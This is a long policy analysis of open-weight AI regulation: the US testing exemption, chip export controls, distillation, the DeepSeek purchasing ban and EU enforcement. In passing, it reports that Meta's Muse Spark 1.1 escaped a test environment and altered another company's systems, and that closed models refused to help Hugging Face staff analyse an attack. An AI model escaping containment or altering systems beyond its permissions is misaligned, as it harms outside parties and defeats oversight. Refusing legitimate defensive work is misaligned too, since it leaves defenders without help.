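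The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can control or easily trace modified copies. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that more outside researchers can find faults in a model they can inspect. They also ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to avoid "premature restrictions", and not to treat all distillation as theft. The letter does not mention China. The signatories list rigorous evaluation and red-teaming among the benefits of openness, and they do not ask for an exemption from testing.

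### What each group said it wanted

Nvidia argues for open models on security grounds. On 27 July it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, with SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and more than 25 other founding members, to promote them as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Its best example was the break-in at Hugging Face, whose staff turned to an open-weight model after closed models refused to help analyse the attack. Nvidia says the world needs both open and closed models. It also sells chips to whoever runs either kind, and Forlini points out that this matters more to Nvidia as OpenAI and Anthropic try to depend on it less, partly by building their own chips.

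In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. He also said Meta could afford to give its models away because its business did not depend on selling access to them. The second reason is weaker now that Meta has sold access to a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, though it planned to publish the weights of the next version.

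Start-ups care mainly about price and independence. Michele Catasta, president of Replit, which builds software tools on other companies' models, told Forlini that a ban would "create an awful precedent" and that Chinese models put welcome pressure on prices. Y Combinator's Luther Lowe said in November that a crackdown on open weights would hurt companies trying to challenge the incumbents.

OpenAI talked about access. Brockman told reporters on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing," but he did not explicitly oppose a ban. OpenAI has released open weights, but most of its income comes from closed models. Forlini suspects that OpenAI was mainly worried about letting the government decide which models a company may offer, which would have been a reasonable worry after June.

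Anthropic was the only major American frontier developer that did not sign. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought banning American businesses from using open-weight models would be useless against attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead wanted tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

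Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he argued that a capable model might help someone produce a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence took years to develop and distribute. He would settle the question by testing models before release. That seems right for both hacking and biology, since the balance between attack and defence can differ between the two fields and the Hugging Face case is evidence about only one of them.

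People outside the industry who worry about safety disagree on a remedy. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants compulsory tests and a ban on models that fail them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make developing safer open-weight models a national priority, arguing that the world will otherwise build on Chinese ones. Five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on permanent testing for the most advanced American models. They complained that the current case-by-case restrictions made Chinese models look more predictable.

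### The August exemption

On 4 August, officials presented the finished testing framework to staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI at the White House. They did not publish it, and press reports from the meeting seem at first to contradict one another.

Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that the framework exempted open models made by American companies. Bloomberg reported, in *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times), that officials had exempted the open-weight models of Chinese rivals. Both accounts can be true if, as Reuters reported in *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* (The Business Times), the government would not test open-weight models at all. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White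 House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, heard the same as Reuters from three people familiar with the policy.

Ramkumar's description of the framework also fits this reading. It says the framework covers only models that are closed, American and at the state of the art in hacking, which excludes a Chinese open-weight model because it is neither closed nor American. Most likely, officials exempted all open-weight models, and some reporters emphasised the exemption of American models while others emphasised that of Chinese ones. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), drawing on American reports, adds that open-weight models might still have to undergo review later if their abilities jumped.

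The exemption changed very little for Chinese developers. They were never likely to hand an unreleased model to the National Security Agency, and American officials can test a Chinese model once it is publicly available, as they did with Kimi K3. But the government gave up early access to open-weight models from American companies, which it might have persuaded to cooperate. The exemption also left the burden of testing mainly on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose customers may now have to wait for a new model when an open-weight rival's customers do not.

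MacCarthy thinks the campaign "overshot its mark". Its supporters had set out to stop a ban, and they came away with an exemption from tests that few of them had publicly opposed. He points to Meta as an example of the result. On 5 August Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had got out of a test environment and altered another company's systems. Its successor would be exempt from government testing simply because Meta planned to publish the weights. (Ramkumar's sources thought Meta's models might not be advanced enough to need testing in any case.)

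Testers can measure what an open-weight model is able to do with its safeguards removed, which is what a government would want to know before anyone can download it. This answers a common defence of the exemption, that testing such a model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards. MacCarthy replies to the same defence that people can also fine-tune closed models or copy them by distillation. That reply is weak because the owner of a closed model can watch for both and close the user's account.

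MacCarthy argues that a ban on dangerous models could be enforced through the large American sites and cloud companies that distribute and host them, which would at least make the models unattractive to ordinary businesses. It is less clear whether he is right about enforcement, since a ban would do much less against a determined attacker who already had a copy. He also thinks the exemption wasted leverage, because the United States could have made access to its market conditional on testing and used that in talks with China.

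The letter came eleven days before the meeting, and MacCarthy gives the campaign part of the credit for what followed. But the administration had supported open-weight models before Kimi K3 appeared, and its cyber director, Sean Cairncross, opposed any compulsory regime, which he said would be obsolete within 48 hours. The campaign probably had more effect on the proposed ban, which had not happened by late November, than on a testing scheme whose designers already sympathised with the campaign.

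Ten days after the meeting, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. If a jump in ability could end the exemption of open-weight models from review, this was an obvious candidate. Yet on 24 November a White House official still described the administration's policy as "strong support" for open weights, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. The alliance had also become close. According to people familiar with the matter cited in the same report, Trump and Vice-President Vance had intervened in the Nvidia board's decision to reinstate Huang as chief executive, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models.

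Kimi K3 and its successors also changed the position of politicians who are hostile to China. In a letter, Senator Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, asked for a ban on government contractors using Chinese models and for active support of an American open-weight industry. The two House committee chairmen made a similar request in November. The entry of Chinese developers had given these politicians a reason to promote open-weight releases, which a safety regulator would want to slow down.

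### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

After Anthropic declined to sign the letter, Sacks wrote that "they won't stop until they kneecap open source". The Next Web reported that Bill Gurley of the investment firm Benchmark thought Anthropic was reluctant because open weights compete with its business. More generally, this is a charge of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees.

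In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) found that high training costs and low running costs push the market for the most capable models towards a few large companies. They warned that these companies might lobby to keep newcomers out. They also thought that companies facing less competition might spend more on safety, and that open models reduce concentration but make misuse easier. Regulators who set safety rules may therefore also be deciding how much competition there will be.

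Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's proposed AI regulator could be captured without anyone intending it. He would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision, and companies would have a significant say over safety reviews. If only closed developers go through those reviews, they are also the most likely to shape them.

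Anthropic replies that the rules it asks for would bind Anthropic itself. Amodei spoke favourably of proposals to test the most capable models regardless of origin and exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities. He also opposed a ban on Anthropic's cheapest competitors, the measure that would have helped the company most directly.

The same test can affect developers unequally. If a closed developer's model fails, the developer can add filters or limit access and still launch it, but an open-weight developer cannot. Opponents of equal testing can fairly call this a disadvantage for open developers. Supporters can fairly reply that it follows from a real difference in risk, and that a rule that hid the difference would be worse. The two sides disagree about how much extra risk open weights bring, and refusing to test open-weight models before release makes that harder to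 settle.

Nobody can observe a company's motives, but some kinds of behaviour are better evidence than others. Support is more convincing when it costs the supporter something, when it survives a change in the supporter's business, and when the supporter would accept a version of the rule that is easier on rivals but just as safe. By this standard the record is mixed for almost everyone:

- Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before any rule required it to, and it opposed the ban. But its proposals on chips and distillation would both hold back its Chinese competitors, so they cannot tell us much about its motives.
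- OpenAI signed a letter defending its competitors, which is not what one would expect from a company trying to raise rivals' costs. Signing was cheap, though, and it came only after most of the industry had taken the same side.
- Meta and Mistral argued for openness when they had few closed models to sell. Both later closed some of their best ones, and both still signed.
- Nvidia's interest and its argument have pointed the same way throughout. A better test would come if a popular open-weight model ran best on a competitor's chips.

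Axios observes that a company's business model can help predict its position on open weights. This was a fair summary on 24 July but was less accurate by 26 July, when Google and OpenAI had joined the supporters of open weights. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as alone in defending a business model that all three companies depend on, so commercial interest alone does not explain their positions.

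Yandle's account would suggest that a legislator can often judge a rule by its text rather than its supporters' motives. If open-weight developers can meet a requirement before release, such as an outside evaluation, it is hard to explain as mere protection for incumbents. A duty to control copies after release deserves more suspicion because it amounts to a ban on open-weight release, whatever its supporters intended.

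### A bill, and a proposed trade

By September 2026, debate in Congress had shifted from restricting open-weight models to promoting American ones. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, advanced in Congress early that month but had not yet passed. It would promote the use of qualifying American open models at home and abroad and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries". This account comes from *GT Voice: Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that accuses Washington of double standards. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) summarises the bill in much the same way. These measures impose no obligations on American developers, so few of them have reason to oppose the bill, but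 it also does little about the risks of American open-weight models.

The leading closed developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust claims when they cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting this protection only to companies that promise to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, with an independent risk evaluation before each release.

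The schedule matters because American open releases have been occasional and voluntary, so businesses cannot plan around them. Chinese developers release more often and with fewer restrictions. The institute reports that, among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5%.

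The trade is a clever way to build a coalition. It offers closed developers legal protection they have asked for, start-ups a steady supply of cheap models, and politicians an American alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek. Safety advocates would get evaluation before release, when it can still make a difference. A company would accept if the protection was worth more to it than the sales it lost to its own free models. Some might decide it wasn't and keep cooperating informally at their own legal risk.

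The proposal could fail at the evaluation. The institute accepts that the released models must be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, without giving away their developers' secrets, and it calls the range that meets all three conditions narrow. GLM-5.3 has probably made it narrower. An American model that matched it at hacking would be dangerous by the standards Washington applied in April, and a weaker one might not win back many customers. An evaluator could approve the stronger model because attackers already have GLM-5.3, but then the least cautious foreign developer would set the American safety standard.

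## Controls on chips, copying and purchasing when developers cannot be bound

Moonshot and Zhipu have no duty to show American officials a model before releasing it, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Officials have therefore turned to what American law can still reach: the chips a foreign developer trains on, the American models it may copy, the customers who buy its products and the services that host its weights.

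Timing limits all of these controls. Chip rules affect only models that a developer has yet to train, and a purchasing ban affects only who uses a released model, so neither takes a downloaded copy away from an attacker.

### Chips and rented computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the licensing requirements to 43 countries because buyers were routing chips through other places, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Chinese companies could still use advanced chips by renting computing time from data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which became some of the largest importers of these chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

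On 16 November 2026, BIS published an interim rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. An exporter now needs a licence for chips it knows are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies, or their subsidiaries anywhere, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving such customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

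The limit is low for a frontier developer but still allows useful work. At the rate DeepSeek reported for training V3, 757 H100s could repeat V3's training in about five months. Judging only by its size, Kimi K3 may have taken eight or nine times as much computation, in which case repeating its training would take more than three years. The rule could therefore hold back large new base models if data centre operators obey it.

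A developer might try to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, since BIS adds them together only if they share work. That would suit some kinds of post-training better than training a new base model, and Zhipu credits post-training for all of GLM-5.3's gains. BIS has closed part of this gap. It now interprets a 2023 rule as requiring a licence whenever a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported.

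Enforcement depends on chip sellers knowing their customers' customers. A seller must obtain the data centre's own records of who rents from it and who owns those companies. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives sellers a strong reason to ask, but a Chinese developer could still rent through an intermediary whose ownership is hard to trace.

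Smuggling is the older way to get around the controls. Nvidia's Jensen Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. A week earlier, the Commerce Department had added Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying restricted chips to China, to its Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

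The interim rule may also be vulnerable in court. BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over such services, but Congress did not pass the bill. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without it.

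The government has also undercut its own controls. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that none had shipped by then and that Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments. If Alibaba had received its chips, a limit of 758 rented chips would have constrained it very little.

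### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress may take some of this discretion away. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve adding three chip bills to the annual defence authorisation bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill or released its text, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

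| Bill | Main effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and restricts remote access to advanced chips | Cannot recover chips that are already there |
| Chip Security Act | Requires advanced chips sold abroad to carry a means of tracking their location or inventory | The industry has called the technology untested |
| Match Act | Presses allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China, with American controls if talks fail | Companies can still service restricted machines with American permission |

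Eastland describes the first bill as a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban in a revised draft. Either version would make it harder for a later president to trade chip sales for something else.

The main argument against tighter controls is that they encourage foreign substitutes. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, notes that Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles in 1998. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of those rules. The article says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, but gives no source.

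The satellite case is a fair warning about the long run, but in the short run Chinese developers went to the trouble of renting Nvidia chips in other countries, which suggests that Huawei's chips were not good enough or were in short supply. If Huawei's chips improve, tighter American rules will matter less, and those rules will have helped China's chip industry gain part of its home market.

### Copying through customer accounts

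Chip controls do little to stop a developer from copying an American model's abilities. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu and said the Chinese government probably knew about it, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

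Closed developers can act against copying without a new law, because they decide who gets an account. They can ask for proof of identity, block traffic through known proxies and look for customers who send long series of similar questions. But a patient copier can make its accounts look ordinary. A copier that wanted 10 billion tokens of answers in a month and had 10,000 accounts would need only about 33,000 tokens a day from each, which could pass for a programmer's normal use.

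Such a campaign would be easier to detect if developers shared information. Together they might notice the same payment details or batches of questions, even if each had seen only a few suspicious accounts. The leading developers want protection from antitrust claims before they cooperate more closely, so this may depend on Congress. Stricter checks also inconvenience honest customers, some of whom may prefer an open-weight model that requires no identification. Checks cannot prevent a developer from training on answers that other people have already posted online.

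Sanctions would punish copying after the fact. The administration was considering them in July, and the Entity List would be a convenient way to impose them. Zhipu was already on that list when it released GLM-5.3, so being listed evidently did not stop it from building a strong model. Listing makes it harder for Zhipu to buy American technology, but it does not stop Americans from downloading the company's models.

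Listed companies can also try to avoid the restrictions by buying through subsidiaries. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later, after trade negotiations with China, it suspended the rule for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Developers have less reason to fear sanctions if they expect their government to negotiate their removal.

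The two House chairmen who investigated Chinese models want tougher action against copying and closer official scrutiny of American data-labelling companies that supply training data to Chinese developers. Those sales should be easier to police than distillation because the seller is an American company with accounts and contracts. But a Chinese developer could hire labellers outside the United States.

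### The order against DeepSeek

On 24 July 2026 the Homeland Security secretary ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already had. The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's models. It took effect immediately, but the department did not publish it until 20 October.

The ban also affects some private businesses. Contractors covered by the standard federal clauses must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek in their work for the government. They have three business days to report anything they find, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). A company that does both government and private work may find it simpler to stop using DeepSeek altogether. Otherwise, private businesses and individuals remain free to use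 it, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

The department's reasons for the order apply more to DeepSeek's own service than to its weights. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* lists three: user data is stored in China, prompts are sent to Chinese servers, and there are security flaws. An agency that runs a downloaded model on its own isolated server sends no prompts to China. The department also warned that the models themselves might contain malware, but the research it cited was about DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). It is reasonable to worry about hidden faults in the weights, but the department's published reasons include little evidence of them.

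The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it does not cover GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that CAISI rated most capable at hacking. The House chairmen want to extend the ban to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work. They also want to remove these models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reports that none of the recommendations had become law and that the investigation did not establish that Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or data leak at Airbnb, Anysphere or DoorDash.

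A ban in critical infrastructure would cost more to carry out than one in government offices. Small hospitals and water utilities may not know which model the software they buy uses, and many have little money to replace it. A ban would help most where a model can take actions itself, such as changing network settings, and much less where it only summarises letters.

### Finding out which model is inside a product

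A buyer can't enforce any of these bans without knowing where a model came from. In the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen say that models are harder for inspectors to locate than telecoms equipment. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that another company then sells. Replacing the model can take months.

The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components in a system. Anysphere would have had to list Kimi K2.5 when it sold Composer 2, instead of disclosing it after the launch. The list would be useful whatever country a model came from, since a hospital that learned of a dangerous fault in a model could check at once whether its systems used that model.

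A dishonest supplier could leave a model off the list. Investigators can sometimes catch this by comparing weights, because a lightly fine-tuned model stays very similar to the original. Distillation would be much harder to detect, since a model trained only on Qwen's answers need not share any of Qwen's weights. Officials would also have to decide when a modified model stops counting as Chinese. They could use the EU's threshold for modified models, a third of the original training computation, but a model could meet that threshold and still contain whatever fault the ban was meant to keep out.

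### Cloud hosts and download sites

Hosts have the most influence over the largest models. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes, roughly ten times the memory of a single H200 chip. Few people own that much hardware, so if American cloud companies refused to run the model, most American businesses would lose their easiest way to use it. Smaller models fit on an office computer, so a refusal would affect them much less.

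A refusal could also leave some customers worse off. A company that could no longer run Kimi K3 through an American provider, as Airbnb does with its Chinese models, might switch to Moonshot's own service, where Moonshot would control both the model and the company's data. It may be better for hosts to keep offering the model and monitor for misuse, as closed developers do. Monitoring restores some of the oversight that a developer gives up by publishing its weights, although anyone with enough hardware can avoid it by running the model themselves.

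Download sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, but by then other people have copies and can post them elsewhere under new names. Alibaba's ModelScope, a similar site in China, would have no reason to follow an American request. Removal would mostly affect ordinary users, who would notice immediately because many programs download a model by name during installation. An attacker with a saved copy would be unaffected.

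A download site can do more before publication. American sites could wait for a government or independent test between a model's announcement and the release of its weights, a gap of two weeks for GLM-5.3, and decline to carry a model that failed. This would slow the spread of a dangerous model during the first weeks, when defenders are still fixing the flaws it can be used to find, but it would not prevent the release.

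### Supplying an American alternative

Governments can also try to replace a foreign model with a domestic one instead of restricting it. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it on biology and hacking tasks to see what an attacker might achieve, and concluded that it stayed below the company's High threshold. The US government can ask an American developer to run such tests and can check the results, but it cannot expect the same cooperation from Zhipu.

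But gpt-oss came out in August 2025, and the best open-weight models improve every few months, so one release does not keep customers supplied for long. Mint reports that the House chairmen therefore propose a national initiative combining public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. "Lawful access" appears to mean distillation with permission. An American open-weight developer could legally train on a closed model's outputs, while the government tried to stop Chinese developers from doing the same.

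Closed developers would want something in return for helping to train models that compete with their own. A good free American model might take customers from them who have so far avoided Chinese models. It could therefore raise L, the sales that a company loses by keeping its safety promises, as much as a foreign rival does. The government could limit that increase by requiring every developer that accepts public computing power to go through the same tests and delays as the closed companies.

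The initiative's safety benefit is that hospitals, banks and software companies would rely on models whose developers had tested them, fixed reported faults and answered to an American regulator. A domestic model does not stop dangerous abilities from spreading, because attackers can keep using GLM-5.3 or switch to the American model if it is better.

### How the old rules are changing

| Control | Latest known position | Mode of change |
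|---|---|---|
| Limit on computing that foreign data centres provide to Chinese companies | BIS interim rule, November 2026 | Layering |
| Licence when a Chinese company is a data centre's main user | New interpretation of a 2023 rule | Conversion |
| End of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule | BIS formally rescinded it in November | Displacement |
| Chip provisions in the defence bill | Leaders approved them; Congress had not passed the bill by 4 December | Layering |
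| Sanctions for distillation | Under consideration in July | Conversion, if officials use the Entity List |
| Removal of DeepSeek from federal systems | In force | Conversion, in a mild form |
| Wider purchasing bans and the AI bill of materials | House chairmen's recommendations | Layering |
| Refusal by hosts to carry dangerous models | Proposal | Layering |
| National open-weight initiative | House chairmen's recommendation | Layering |

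The Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). It is an odd case of displacement because BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS removed the licence requirement for weights and kept its focus on chips.

The order against DeepSeek is only a mild conversion. It relies on a 2018 law that, as Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains, grew out of the government's ban on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of security software. Congress passed the law so that the government could remove a foreign supplier's products. Officials are stretching it when they apply it to weights that an agency can run without any connection to the supplier.

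Conversion has been quick because the executive branch could do it alone. This matches Mahoney and Thelen's expectation for rules that give officials wide discretion and opponents a weak veto. But a later administration can drop a new interpretation as easily as this one adopted it, which is a good reason for Congress to write the chip controls into law.

### Safety or advantage

Foreign developers cannot escape these controls by adopting safer practices. If Zhipu built much stronger safeguards or sent its next model to CAISI before release, nothing in the chip rule would entitle it to more computing power. The rule depends on where a company or its parent has its headquarters, and the purchasing bans depend on who developed the model, so a careless developer in a friendly country would face neither.

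Some details suggest commercial motives. The administration allowed the H200 sales in exchange for 25% of the revenue, which is hard to explain as a safety measure. Other details suggest security concerns. BIS exempts recommender systems, which it would have little reason to do if it only wanted to hurt Chinese companies, and agencies have good reason to keep their data off Chinese servers whether or not a model is dangerous.

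The best safety argument for seeking an advantage is that a developer with a longer lead can be more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, a leader takes fewer risks when its nearest rival is further behind, and one of Anthropic's promises to delay applies only while the company has a significant lead. Chip controls could lengthen a developer's lead, but they cannot make it use the extra time for safety. An American developer that used those months to train a more powerful model would break no rule.

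Blanket controls also give Chinese developers no incentive to invest in safety, because careful and careless developers face the same restrictions. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments and delayed GLM-5.3's weights, but it remained on the Entity List and gained no better access to American chips. BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so it could count independent testing before release in a developer's favour. American officials might reasonably refuse to help a strategic rival in exchange for such testing, and Beijing might forbid its companies to accept those terms.

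## How new jurisdictions alter existing bargains

Chinese developers are subject to regulation by China and the EU as well as the United States. The EU's AI Act applies to any model they offer in Europe. American developers are likewise subject to EU rules and to the laws of several US states. When a jurisdiction introduces new rules, a developer can follow them everywhere, follow them only where they apply, or stay out of that market.

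### When a large market exports its rules

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set standards for companies worldwide without any other government's agreement. Her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020) gives five conditions for it. The market must be too large for companies to give up, and its regulators must have the expertise and power to enforce their rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere and apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it cheaper to follow the strict rules everywhere than to keep separate versions of a product.

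Suppose a developer earns π in Europe and spends k to meet European rules there. Applying the same rules in the rest of the world would cost it w, and keeping a separate European version would cost d. It enters Europe if

π > k + (the smaller of w and d)

and it applies European rules worldwide if w is also below d. With π at 100, k at 10, w at 20 and d at 30, in millions of dollars, it spends 30 and follows the rules everywhere. If d were only 5, it would build a European version and change nothing elsewhere. If π were 25 and the other figures stayed the same, it would stay out.

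Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They tentatively expected companies to adopt parts of the Act worldwide, especially large American companies whose systems the Act would class as high-risk. They also expected other governments to copy parts of it. Making a separate version of a system for Europe costs more when a rule affects the early stages of development. A developer can label its model's output for European users only, but it would have to train a second model to follow a rule about training data only in Europe.

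On this account, safety testing should spread easily, because a developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before launching it in Europe has also tested the model it sells in America. But the developer can still launch in America first, so testing may not delay the American launch.

The same mechanism can spread American rules. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Americans lost access too because a separate American version was impossible at short notice.

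### Withholding a model from Europe

A company can resist a jurisdiction's rules if it can do without that market for a while and the government there worries about missing out. It has more bargaining power if another jurisdiction offers easier terms, because it can launch or invest there first. Delay is usually a more credible threat than permanent refusal, because the company gives up less by waiting.

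In 2024 Meta withheld the licence for its multimodal Llama 3.2 models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main complaint at the time was about European privacy law and the use of personal data for training, so the case is weak evidence about the AI Act. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has also excluded the EU from its licences for several Hunyuan models.

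These exclusions apply to weights that anyone can download. A European who ignores the licence can get a copy from someone else, and Meta's terms let Europeans use products that other companies build on the restricted models. The developer can therefore say it has not entered the European market even though people there use its model.

In January 2025, the Italian data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that month that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority rejected this and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The order could affect DeepSeek's app and website, but Italians could still run its published models on their own computers.

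Downloadable weights weaken the Brussels effect, which depends most on the value of the European market. A developer that charges nothing for its model may earn very little in Europe, so the threat of exclusion hardly matters to it. On the other hand, the same file serves every country, so it is hard to split an open-weight model into a European version and a version for everyone else. If the developer does test the model to European standards, users everywhere benefit, but the EU has difficulty giving it a reason to do so.

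### The EU's new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through appointed experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal or recall. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

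No fine or recall under these powers appears to be on record by early December, but four months is too short to conclude much from that. The first large fine under the EU's data protection law, €50 million against Google, came eight months after that law took effect.

Most developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there to keep their documents and deal with regulators. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it but may struggle to collect if the developer has no European assets. A recall order would also do little about weights people have already downloaded.

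The European Commission has more influence over European businesses that use Tencent's model than over Tencent itself. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer can avoid responsibility by clearly excluding the EU from its model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company takes on the duties of the model's provider. Tencent's exclusion of the EU could therefore leave a European software company responsible for documenting a model it did not train.

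This rule could restore some of the market pressure that free downloads remove. A manufacturer that wants to use Qwen or Hunyuan in its products would have reason to choose a developer willing to supply the documents and accept the duties. That could make testing commercially worthwhile for a developer that wants European customers. Because the pressure would come only from legitimate businesses, attackers could still use any model.

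### Chinese rules at home

China's 2023 interim measures require security assessments and registration for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. They cover services offered to the public in China, so they largely don't apply to publishing weights for foreigners. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China urged open-model developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a think tank with government ties tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks, according to Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper in The Wire China. Neither step gave officials the power to stop a release.

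In July 2026 Reuters and The Straits Times reported that, according to three unnamed people, China's commerce ministry had held meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Two of the people said the limits could cover both closed and more open models. The sources did not know whether or when any restrictions would take effect.

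A published draft has since confirmed part of this report. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), opened a public consultation until 15 November and required companies to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately. It does not include the new penalties for leaks or the limits on who could fund start-ups that the July sources had mentioned.

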